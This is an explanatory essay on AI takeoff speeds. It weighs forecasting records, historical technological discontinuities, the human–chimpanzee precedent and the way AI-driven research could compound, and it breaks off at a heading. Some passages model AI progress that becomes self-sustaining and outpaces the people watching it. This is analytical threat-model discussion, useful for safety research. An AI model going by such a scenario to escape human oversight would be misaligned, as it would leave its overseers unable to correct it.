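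Both men had thought gold unlikely, so the result also counts against their shared expectations. A commenter under the 2022 post had put the chance at 30%. By the same arithmetic, the result favors the commenter over Yudkowsky by a factor of 1.9, almost as much as it favors Yudkowsky over Christiano. Christiano later wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, which means he underestimated its speed but was not necessarily wrong about continuity.

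### A large miss without a jump

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasts, made such an error. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews predictions he made for a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. He predicted that the best model would solve 32% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

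Todd attributes his errors to how he made his forecasts rather than to a sudden break in progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also treated equal percentage-point gains as equally hard, when a move from 2% to 4% is more like one from 10% to 20% than one from 10% to 12%.

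An invented example illustrates the second mistake. If a score starts at 2% and the odds of solving a problem rise tenfold every year, the score goes to 17%, 67% and 95% over the next three years. The rate of improvement is constant, but the yearly gains are 15, 50 and 28 points. Someone who extends the first year's gain in a straight line will predict 32% for the second year, when the true figure is 67%.

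FrontierMath scores fit a steady rate of progress only roughly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the score at the start of that year as 2%, or 24% after OpenAI presented o3. Starting from 2%, the odds of a correct answer grew about 33-fold in 2025 and about 23-fold in the first nine months of 2026, a nearly constant pace. Starting from 24%, they only doubled in 2025, so 2026 looks like a sharp acceleration. Todd's miss can be explained without a jump in either case, but the scores are too far apart in time to rule one out.

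People could forecast the benchmark about a year ahead. The median respondent in the survey that Epoch AI describes predicted 40% for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Over longer periods, a small error in the assumed rate of progress leads to a larger error in the forecast. Todd forecast 97% in 2030, and AI almost reached that score more than three years early. Such surprises are therefore poor evidence for Yudkowsky's view, although they give people less reason to take comfort in Christiano's. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one of those problems the month before.

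### Evidence that would separate the two views

Christiano chose world output as his measure, but it can't yet be used to settle the debate. Todd finds no large effect of AI on output or employment so far, which is consistent with both views. Several years of growth near 19%, with people still in control, would be strong evidence for Christiano. Continued normal growth would favour Yudkowsky only if AI became vastly more capable in the meantime, and even then regulation might be holding back useful systems. That outcome would contradict Christiano's economic forecast, but AI's abilities might still have grown smoothly.

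Revenue from imperfect AI systems is a more immediate test. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, more than expert forecasters had expected by the end of the year. This favours Christiano, because customers are paying a great deal for AI that falls well short of what either man meant by powerful. But the sum is only about a thousandth of world output, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that precursors would have less than a tenth of the final effect.

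If a sudden jump in ability depends on one missing insight, the first company to find it should pull far ahead of its rivals, whereas gradual improvement should keep them close together. The two companies' matching Olympiad scores are one observation that fits gradual improvement. But both companies were preparing for the contest, so evaluators would learn more from abilities that nobody had set as a target.

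Developers could already run the most direct test of Yudkowsky's objection that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability. A company could take a leading model's training recipe, train smaller versions that each leave out one major ingredient, and measure their performance on tasks chosen beforehand. If most versions kept most of the ability, a weaker precursor would usually be nearly as useful, as Christiano assumes. If leaving out a single ingredient often reduced performance to almost nothing, Yudkowsky's Wright brothers analogy would fit better, and a rival's steady scores would offer little reassurance about what it might build next.

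## Nuclear weapons and other past technologies: how often progress jumped

Yudkowsky's examples of the Wright brothers and Bitcoin don't show how often a technology breaks sharply with what came before. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, studied the history of technology to find out. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the playing strength of chess programs.

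### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers followed the same steps for each trend:

1. They chose a measure, such as the length of the longest bridge span, and collected past records.
2. They fitted a trend to the records before each advance, usually a straight line or exponential growth.
3. They worked out how many years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate, and subtracted the years that had actually passed since the last record.
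4. They counted a result of more than 10 years as a moderate jump and more than 100 years as a large one. They called a jump "robust" if it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

Suppose that a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend:

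(800 − 600)/2 − 5 = 95.

How often progress appears to have jumped depends heavily on the shape of the trend fitted to earlier data. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges, whose longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which put it about 130 years ahead of a linear trend. Against an exponential trend, it was only about 54 years ahead. The choice of trend matters even more for the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. The ship was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accelerates the way naval ship sizes had.

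### Ten clear cases

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress, and 15 had at least one equal to more than a hundred. Ten events caused large, robust jumps in twelve of the trends, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
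| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
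| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Some famous advances did not count as jumps. US deaths from syphilis were already falling quickly, and penicillin caused no jump in that progress. Chess programs improved between 1984 and 2018 without any jump of more than ten years' progress. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that helped start the current wave of AI, did not count as a jump in image recognition either, though the earlier trend covered only two years.

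Jumps often came with trend breaks. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress after it than before.

### Nuclear weapons by weight and by cost

Nuclear weapons are the largest jump in the table and the one people cite most often. Over about a thousand years, earlier explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. That is another 11 doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and arrives at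 about 7,000 years. Other ways of fitting the trend give more than 3,000.

The same study estimates what it cost to produce as much explosive energy as a ton of TNT, in roughly 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of building one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, average including development | $111,000 |
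| US plan for 3,000 nuclear weapons, 2013 | $400 |

By this measure the first atomic bombs were no improvement, and the much lower cost came later. The estimates are rough, and the price of one more bomb comes from a remark the pilot of the Nagasaki mission made just before take-off. The figures for TNT and ammonium nitrate also leave out the cost of the rest of the bomb, so conventional weapons cost more than the table shows. AI Impacts found too few early prices to fit a trend, so there is no way to calculate a jump in cost as there is for weight.

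Whether nuclear weapons were discontinuous depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* points out that energy per dollar may be the better measure of progress if the goal is to explode things cheaply. But an air force that wants one plane to destroy a city cares about energy per unit of weight. The first transatlantic telegraph was similarly a huge advance for short messages but not for long ones. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner.

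Christiano argues that competition keeps progress smooth. Competition should smooth the measures that buyers pay for, and cost is closer to those than energy per unit of weight is. The bomb's early costs are therefore compatible with his argument, but they offer little reassurance about safety, because the bomb transformed warfare before it was cheap.

### New physics, new money or a hidden threshold

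Nuclear weapons seem to support the view that a new kind of technology must arrive in a jump. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, gives two physical reasons for the size of the jump. Nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per unit of weight as chemical ones, with a wide gap between the strongest chemical fuel and the weakest nuclear one. A bomb also needs a critical mass to sustain a chain reaction, so a weak first version was hardly possible. The wartime budget made the bomb arrive sooner but did not make the jump larger. Grace argues that people would still have gone straight from no nuclear weapons to powerful ones even if they had spent a little on the problem each year for centuries.

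The writer Gwern objected in a comment that engineers can make very weak nuclear weapons. The American Davy Crockett had the force of only about 10 tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that the Davy Crockett was also small, so its power per unit of weight was closer to that of other nuclear weapons. The jump therefore remains on that measure, but the reply doesn't settle whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to build in 1945.

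Korzekwa adds a more economic reason in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*. He argues that the first version of a new device is almost always terrible, and that nuclear weapons are the clearest exception because the material was so scarce and expensive that the builders had to solve the practical problems before their first test. Lasers had at least as great a physical advantage over other lights as nuclear weapons had over other explosives, but the first laser was not very useful, because failed attempts were cheap and nobody needed it to work well. AI Impacts found only one jump in the brightness of artificial light, which came from argon flashes in 1943, before anyone had built a laser.

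Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, also show that the first example of a new kind of technology need not bring the biggest jump in progress. In 1986 researchers found a superconductor in an unexpected class of ceramics, 26 years ahead of the temperature trend. The 140-year jump came a year later, from another ceramic in the same class. The new class raised the rate of progress from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year.

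Other jumps needed no new physical principle. The ship *Great Eastern* seems to have been built mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted to build it. It lost money, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous known record was about one mile. It was inaccurate and had a small payload, and Grace suggests such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building.

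These cases and the overall numbers fit the idea that jumps happen when someone suddenly spends heavily on a measure that others have neglected. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures closer to its purpose. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. None of the six trends that roughly measured how well a product did its job had a jump of more than a hundred years. But some trends overlap, including four for the tallest structure or building, so one pyramid counts several times. Grace still lists the effect of effort on jumps as an open question.

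The Atlantic crossings suggest a third explanation, that a technology can improve gradually but has to pass a threshold before it can set a record. Planes became faster and flew farther year by year, but none could set a transatlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles. The plane that did so in 1919 was about four times as fast as the best liners. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, so if it had had the range to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Missiles had to pass a similar threshold, because an unpowered projectile can cross an ocean only if it starts out extremely fast. Grace thinks someone who had watched rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

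In Adler's terms, the difference between a plane that can cross the Atlantic and one that can't is superficial, because the underlying difference is in range. The record jumped even though range and speed had both been improving gradually. Neither a new physical principle nor heavy investment explains all ten cases. A new kind of technology is neither necessary nor sufficient for a jump.

### How common are jumps?

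AI Impacts chose to study trends in which someone suspected a jump. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the aim was to learn how easily one can find large jumps and where they occur. The group found a large, robust jump in 32% of the trends, and it treats that share as a loose upper bound because of how it chose them. It also says it may have missed jumps in some trends because it examined them for only short periods.

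Many records are also sparse or unreliable. The robustness test partly addresses this by excluding jumps from trends too noisy to extrapolate. Only 14 of the 39 large jumps passed. Grace expects many small errors, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (Sempere, 2020), he judged, mostly from encyclopedia articles, that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps "big", or 24% of the 50 technologies. That seems far higher than the "extremely low base rate" that AI Impacts uses when it discusses AI. Sempere also thinks the robustness test excludes real jumps that are poorly documented, such as the fall in book prices after printing arrived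 in Europe.

An AI Impacts researcher commented that the group had already studied eight of Sempere's technologies. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. The researcher also noted that some entries, such as robotics, cover many technologies, so the rate of big jumps for any single technology should be lower. Sempere checked and found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow categories, though medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad ones.

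Much of the apparent conflict between Sempere's and AI Impacts' figures comes from comparing different things. Sempere's 24% is the chance that a technology has a big jump at some point in its history. He guesses that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests, which leaves about one technology in ten, and he puts the chance of a jump in such a technology at about 1% a year. That works out to about 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random, the same as AI Impacts' average for its trends. At that rate, the chance of a large, robust jump is about 1% over a decade and 10% over a century. The match may be partly a coincidence, because Sempere's 1% a year counts only the time since 1750, or since the technology began if that was later, while some of AI Impacts' trends go back thousands of years.

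### From past technologies to AI

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) applies the base rate to artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's). It finds no compelling reason to expect jumps more often there than elsewhere, but leaves the question open. Sempere adjusts his estimate upwards. He gives a 30% chance that AI ever has a large, robust jump and, if it does, about a 2% chance of the jump each year, which together imply about a 3% chance over five years. He says he did not reach these numbers in a principled way.

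A base rate is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows little about how a technology works. It can also correct the belief that jumps never happen, or that every important invention causes one. It can't identify the year of a jump, and a jump somewhere in the history of AI need not come when AI matches human abilities. Knowledge of how the technology works can quickly outweigh the base rate. One of Korzekwa's critics pointed out that a physicist could have learned far more about the bomb from the masses of uranium and its fission products than from the past improvement of explosives.

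AI Impacts also leaves out the first appearance of anything new. The number of scooters of a given brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely far ahead of a flat trend, and any new kind of AI would cause the same trivial jump. The group argues that an important new ability should also show up in some broader measure that was already improving, such as how well people turn resources into profit. This test is sensible for economic effects but less useful for a danger that nobody has been measuring.

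Measuring jumps in years of progress is also difficult for AI because progress is so fast. If a measure doubles every six months, ten years of progress is a millionfold improvement, so almost no advance could count as even a moderate jump. The George Washington Bridge counted as a large jump although it did not quite double the previous record. A commenter on Sempere's survey estimated that a secret trillion-dollar AI project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power at a time when known projects cost about $100 million.

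OpenAI's pretraining loss has the same problem. By November 2026, the gap between Cotra and Denain's two trend lines equalled only about four and a half years of progress at the old rate, and several models had contributed to it. Nothing here would meet AI Impacts' threshold, despite the sharp trend break. Researchers should therefore report the size of each AI advance as well as the years of progress it represents, and treat trend breaks separately.

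The method would now work best on measures with natural units and several years of records, such as the price of completing a fixed task, the revenue of AI companies or the length of tasks that models can finish. The Epoch Capabilities Index and percentage scores such as FrontierMath's are less suitable because they lack natural units.

Grace lists as an open question what a more random sample of trends would look like. Researchers could draw such a sample for AI from public records of prices and test results, publish the fitted trends before the next models appear, and count how many results are more than a year ahead of the trend. They should also record how much effort companies put into each measure. If jumps occurred mostly in measures that companies had ignored, that would support Christiano's view. If jumps were just as common in measures that companies compete on, smooth past progress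 on those measures would be a poor guide to how the next model will perform.

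## Humans and chimpanzees: the evolutionary precedent

People who expect a jump in intelligence itself usually cite the evolution of humans from ape-like ancestors, a case that AI Impacts' study of technologies does not cover. A fairly small change in brains seems to have had enormous consequences, so a fairly small change in AI might too. The dispute over whether the human mind differs from other minds in degree or in kind is much older than this argument about AI.

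### Darwin's claim

Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), called the mental gap between humans and the higher animals immense, but held that it was "one of degree and not of kind". He imagined an ape describing its own mind. It could plan a raid on a garden and break nuts with stones, but it would admit that shaping a stone into a tool was beyond it. Darwin's evidence for continuity was that other animals have memory, attention, curiosity and some reason, at least in an early form. He also pointed to human infants, who acquire mental powers so gradually that nobody can say at what age abstract thought begins.

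Darwin conceded that he might be wrong about some abilities. If general concepts or self-consciousness turned out to be unique to humans, he thought they would probably be by-products of other highly developed faculties and, above all, of long use of language. In Adler's terms, such a difference would be a superficial difference in kind, which evolution by small steps could produce.

Elmore separates Darwin's claim that human and animal minds are continuous from his claim that natural selection could not have produced the human mind if they weren't. The second claim is the biological version of the sceptic's inference about AI, and it fails for the same reason.

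### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, accept that the human mind evolved but deny that it is continuous with the minds of other animals. They argue that only humans reason systematically about relations between relations. For example, a preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although nests and doghouses look nothing alike. Other animals can remember where they hid food and which rival was watching, but Penn and colleagues found no good evidence that any of them understands such analogies or reasons about unobservable causes, such as gravity or another animal's beliefs.

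One experiment they rely on, by Fagot and colleagues in 2001, tested two baboons and two people. Each trial began with a sample of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. The subject then had to pick which of two new sets of icons had the same relation among its members. Baboons and people both learned the task and could do it with icons they had never seen. Then the researchers cut the sample from 16 icons to two. The people did about as well as before. The baboons still succeeded when the two icons matched, but did no better than chance when the icons differed.

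Penn and colleagues argue that the baboons were comparing amounts of variety. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is 4 bits for 16 different icons, 1 bit for two different icons and zero for any number of identical ones. An animal that judges by variety will easily tell 4 bits from zero but may confuse 1 bit with zero. Most people instead sort the sets of icons into two categories, counting any variety at all as "different".

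Four subjects is a very small sample, and apes did better than baboons. Three orangutans and a gorilla passed a two-item version of the task without training in symbols. Penn and colleagues answer that an ape could still pass by matching the amount of variety in the two displays. That is possible, but it makes the task a poor test of their theory, because failure would support the theory while success would not count against it.

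The psychologist Edward Wasserman, whose experiments with pigeons and baboons Penn and colleagues cite, thought they might be dismissing animals too quickly. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008), he points out that nobody knows which early experiences lead children to relational thought. Animals given the same experiences might get further. Penn and colleagues had already partly answered this. Researchers had spent decades teaching symbols to apes and other animals, some of them raised almost like human children, and none of these animals had clearly mastered grammar or become better at analogies than untrained animals. But the training may have left out the experiences that matter, since nobody knows which ones do.

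Another critic, Thomas Suddendorf, argued in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) that the gap looks like a discontinuity only because all our closest relatives have died out. In a note, Penn and colleagues accept that all differences in biology are ultimately of degree and that many intermediate steps no longer exist. Their claim is about species alive today, but a forecaster needs to know about the extinct ones to tell whether human abilities appeared suddenly.

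### Three times the neurons

A human brain weighs about 1.5 kg, nearly four times as much as a chimpanzee's, which weighs about 400 g. But weight is a poor guide to the number of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup, staining the cell nuclei and counting a sample under a microscope. She found that a brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy in rodents but only 11 times as heavy in primates.

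Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, used the primate rule to predict that a brain of human size should have 93 billion neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion. A rodent brain of that size would have 12 billion. By this measure, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain that happens to be large. The rule is less accurate for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, where it predicts 25 billion neurons and people have 16 billion. That is a sizeable error, but it counts against the view that humans have exceptionally many cortical neurons for their brain size.

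The location of the neurons also matters. *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2014), reports that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human total. But 98% of them are in the cerebellum, perhaps to control the trunk, and the elephant's cortex has only a third as many neurons as ours.

Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (Striedter, Avise and Ayala, 2013) fills in some of the missing intermediates by applying the primate rule to the skull sizes of extinct species.

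| Species | Estimated neurons |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion |
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 billion |
| Early *Homo* species | 50–60 billion |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 billion |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 billion |
| Modern humans | 86 billion |

These estimates show no sudden increase in the number of neurons late in human evolution. Neanderthals already had about as many neurons as we do, and people with brains like ours lived for a very long time before anyone farmed or wrote. The number of neurons may have been necessary for science and cities, but something else has to explain why they appeared when they did.

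Ability also does not seem to rise in proportion to the number of neurons. A gorilla has roughly three times as many neurons as a baboon, and a human roughly three times as many as a gorilla, yet only humans developed technology on a large scale. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability may grow much faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination. She also suggests that there may be thresholds, but does not say where they would be.

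Penn and colleagues doubt that a larger brain was enough. They describe a computer model of analogy that needs extra machinery to keep a role, such as "lover", separate from whoever fills it. This machinery was hard to build into a neural network, so they think it unlikely that evolution produced it just by enlarging the brain. Counting neurons can't show whether they're right, because two brains with the same number of neurons can be wired differently.

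### The argument for a jump in AI

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats human evolution as evidence of how much extra ability one gets from improving a mind. A forum post, *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, calls it the usual evidence for discontinuous progress. The argument has four premises:

1. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains.
2. Human achievements are vastly greater.
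3. The change in brains caused the difference in achievements.
4. AI development resembles evolution closely enough for a modest change in an AI to have a similar effect.

If all four are true, a modest change in AI could produce a vast change in what it achieves, but this shows only that such a jump is possible. To call it likely, we would also need to know how often modest changes have this effect. Many modest changes in evolution did not, including the step from baboon-sized to gorilla-sized brains.

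Whether the roughly threefold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains is "modest" depends on what it is compared with. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, equivalent to over four successive threefold increases. Parameters are not neurons, but AI developers have already made many threefold increases in parameters, and most did not transform the world.

AI Impacts adds an economic objection. If extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it, so a jump would require a sudden opportunity to use more. Our ancestors may have had one. Herculano-Houzel estimates that each billion neurons uses 6 kilocalories a day, so 60 billion extra neurons would need another 360, probably more than a great ape can spare on a raw diet. She thinks cooking let our ancestors supply that energy. The equivalent for AI would be a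 sudden fall in the cost of computing power, or a new method that let companies use idle chips productively.

### What evolution was selecting for

In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano disputed the fourth premise. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, and for most of history building machines did not help with either. Chimpanzees are therefore bad at technology partly because they were not selected for it. Developers do select AI systems for useful work, so an AI at the chimpanzee stage should be much more useful than a chimpanzee.

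AI Impacts makes the same point about early humans, arguing that it is not clear they were far better than earlier hominids at prospering physically and socially in the short term. It infers that selection for human-like success could have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like us but somewhat worse. This can't be tested, but Penn and colleagues would presumably expect such selection to fail unless the animals also evolved the machinery for relational thought.

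On this account, there had been little evolutionary selection for technology, much as shipbuilders had neglected size before the *Great Eastern*, so technology could jump while reproductive success rose smoothly.

The reply works only for abilities that developers are selecting for. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a forum post that criticises Christiano's argument, raises the question of whether people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AIs. One commenter answered that there must have been simple changes that made chimpanzee-like animals much better at accumulating culture, or humans could not have evolved. The reply therefore depends on whether AI developers would overlook similar changes. They would be most likely to overlook a change whose benefits appear only after many AI systems have worked together for a long time, as the benefits of culture do.

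### A threshold in social learning

The third premise is also open to doubt. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their success less to superior individual intelligence than to superior group intelligence, through innovations such as language. Penn and colleagues quote a strong version of this view from Tomasello and Rakoczy, who thought that if a child somehow survived alone on a desert island until adulthood, its cognitive skills would not be very different from those of other great apes.

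A simple model with invented numbers shows how culture could turn a small difference between individuals into a vast difference between groups. Suppose that each generation passes on a share r of what it knows. It also discovers one unit of knowledge from scratch, plus 5% of whatever the last generation knew, because knowledge helps people find more. Then

K(next) = (r + 0.05) × K(now) + 1.

Knowledge grows without limit if r is above 95%, but levels off if r is lower, because losses eventually cancel out discoveries. The results below assume that knowledge starts at zero.

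| Share passed on | Units after 50 generations | Units after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 20 |
| 94% | 39 | 100 |
| 96% | 64 | 2.1 million |

The groups that pass on 94% and 96% differ only slightly in how well they teach and learn, but the first has a fixed stock of tricks while the second has a culture that keeps growing. This difference in kind is superficial because it comes from an underlying quantity, the share passed on, crossing a threshold of 95%. Individuals in the second group needn't be much cleverer than those in the first.

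Crossing the threshold also doesn't cause an immediate jump. After 50 generations the two groups still look alike, and an observer would have trouble telling which would later build cities. The change is sudden only on a scale of hundreds of generations.

People who disagree about AI can therefore agree about all of this biology. Someone who expects a jump can say that a small improvement in individuals took our ancestors past a threshold, and that AI may have a similar threshold ahead. Someone who expects gradual progress can say that the threshold was in social learning, that evolution wasn't selecting for it, and that growth was slow for a long time afterwards. They disagree about whether AI has such a threshold, whether developers have already passed it, and how quickly its effects would appear.

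### What would be culture for a language model?

Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, because genes do not store what an animal learns. Culture let humans pass that knowledge on. Language models never faced the same limit in the same form, because pretraining gives them a large share of what people have written down over thousands of years. If humans succeeded mainly because they had access to accumulated knowledge, language models have already had that gain, so it can't be a reason to expect another jump. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison with evolution altogether. He is arguing against the claim that training will create a faster learning process inside an AI, as evolution created human learning, and that the AI's abilities will then increase rapidly.

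In *Taking symbols for granted?*, a reply to Penn and colleagues, the psychologist Gary Lupyan raised the related possibility that external symbol systems produced the gap between human and animal minds. If they did, a system trained on those symbols from the start would begin on the human side of that gap.

But a model that inherits human knowledge doesn't automatically add to it. Its parameters usually stay fixed after release, so whatever it works out during one task is lost unless somebody saves it as notes, software or training data for a later model. For AI, the counterpart of r is the share of these discoveries that later systems can use. If that share is still below a threshold, AI systems will depend on people for most new knowledge, and a modest improvement in record-keeping or in judging which results to trust could make the AI systems' own stock of knowledge grow.

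Speed is the main reason to take this possibility seriously. A thousand human generations last about 25,000 years, while a thousand rounds of work at one a day take less than three years. Even a process that began as slowly as the one in the table could then advance too fast for the people watching it to keep up. But AI systems already draw on human discoveries and don't work alone, so their first contributions would be small additions to a stock that was growing anyway, and people would have a chance to measure them.

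### Individuals without culture, and abilities that arrive together

AI Impacts says it would take the evolutionary argument more seriously if individual humans were radically superior to apes on measures that evolution was plausibly selecting for, and if that superiority explained our success better than the ability to share innovations. Nobody can raise a child in isolation to test this, but some people have grown up without parts of human culture. Penn and colleagues point to deaf children with no conventional language to learn who invented sign languages with grammatical structure. They also describe a man who could no longer produce or understand sentences but still managed his family's finances and passed tests of causal reasoning. Both cases suggest that a good deal of human thought does not depend on hearing or using sentences. Neither rules out the influence of culture, since the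 children grew up among other people and the man had once spoken normally.

A better test, following Wasserman's suggestion, would be to give young apes years of the relational games that children play, then compare them with children who have had little exposure to language. The test would use analogies that no one can solve by judging variety. If the apes closed most of the gap, the difference between an individual ape and an individual human would be small, and culture would explain most of the human advantage. If they stayed far behind, the third premise would look stronger, though it would still not follow that AI developers could miss a comparable improvement.

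Evidence from AI would test the fourth premise more directly. Penn and colleagues think that language, theory of mind and complex causal reasoning all require one ability, reasoning about relations, but Suddendorf called it premature to reduce everything to one trait. If a single missing ability holds AI back in the same way, many unrelated skills should rise above their trends at the same model size or the same point in training. Skills that depend on separate components should instead improve at different times, and no single improvement would change much. The early record looks more like the second case, since even different kinds of arithmetic did not improve together on BIG-Bench.

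Those results came from coarse scores and a few model sizes, so they can't rule out a common cause. To test for one, evaluators could choose a wide range of tasks in advance, score them on graded measures and record when each one departs from its trend. They would have to compare these departures rather than raw scores, because scores on almost all tasks rise together when developers spend more on computing power.

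Evaluators could also test for a cultural threshold. A group of identical AI agents, with fixed parameters and no outside help, would work through a long series of related problems, passing notes and tools from each round to the next. Evaluators would then repeat the test with slightly stronger models. If every group's progress levelled off, only at a higher level for stronger models, there would be no sign of a threshold within that range. If one model's progress stalled but a slightly stronger model kept improving round after round, the precedent of human evolution would apply to AI, and evaluators would know roughly where the threshold was.

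## AI research done by AI: when feedback changes the rate of progress

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. If better models speed up research, that research produces better models sooner, and the rate of progress can change. A small change in one number can determine whether this feedback loop dies out, stays level or grows, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

A uranium nucleus releases two or three neutrons when it splits. Some split other nuclei, and the rest escape or are absorbed by other material. Physicists use k for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After a thousand generations, a reaction that began with a million fissions has about 43 per generation if k is 0.99 and about 21 billion if k is 1.01. The atoms and physical laws are the same in both cases, and a builder can go from one to the other by adding a little uranium. In Adler's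 terms, a self-sustaining reactor differs only superficially in kind from an inert pile, because k varies by degree and has a threshold at 1.

There is some warning before this threshold is reached. If an outside source keeps supplying neutrons, a pile below the threshold multiplies them by 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago measured this rise as they stacked their pile, and used it to predict the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. In AI research, people are the outside source, so AI can amplify their work a good deal before it could sustain progress without them.

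### What r measures

The corresponding number for AI research is usually called r (unrelated to the r in the model of culture above). It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of ability that developers get from a given amount of computing power. If r is 1.2, doubling the total research multiplies efficiency by 2^1.2, or about 2.3.

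Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research those chips do each month. Each doubling of the total takes twice as much new research as the last, but the AI now works 2^r times as fast. The doubling therefore takes

2/2^r = 2^(1−r)

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

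| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten | Total gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 3.5 years | 20 years | 256-fold |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 year | 10 years | 1,024-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 4,096-fold |

With r at 1.2, any number of doublings would fit into the first 7.7 years. That can't happen in reality, so r would eventually have to fall as software approached whatever limits it has.

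Research with r below 1 slows down but keeps going, whereas a chain reaction with k below 1 dies out. The value of r determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down, not its initial speed. If so many AI researchers were available that the first doubling took a month instead of a year, all ten doublings would take only 20 months even with r at 0.8. Progress could therefore transform the field before anyone had time to respond, even while it was slowing down.

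### Why estimates of r disagree

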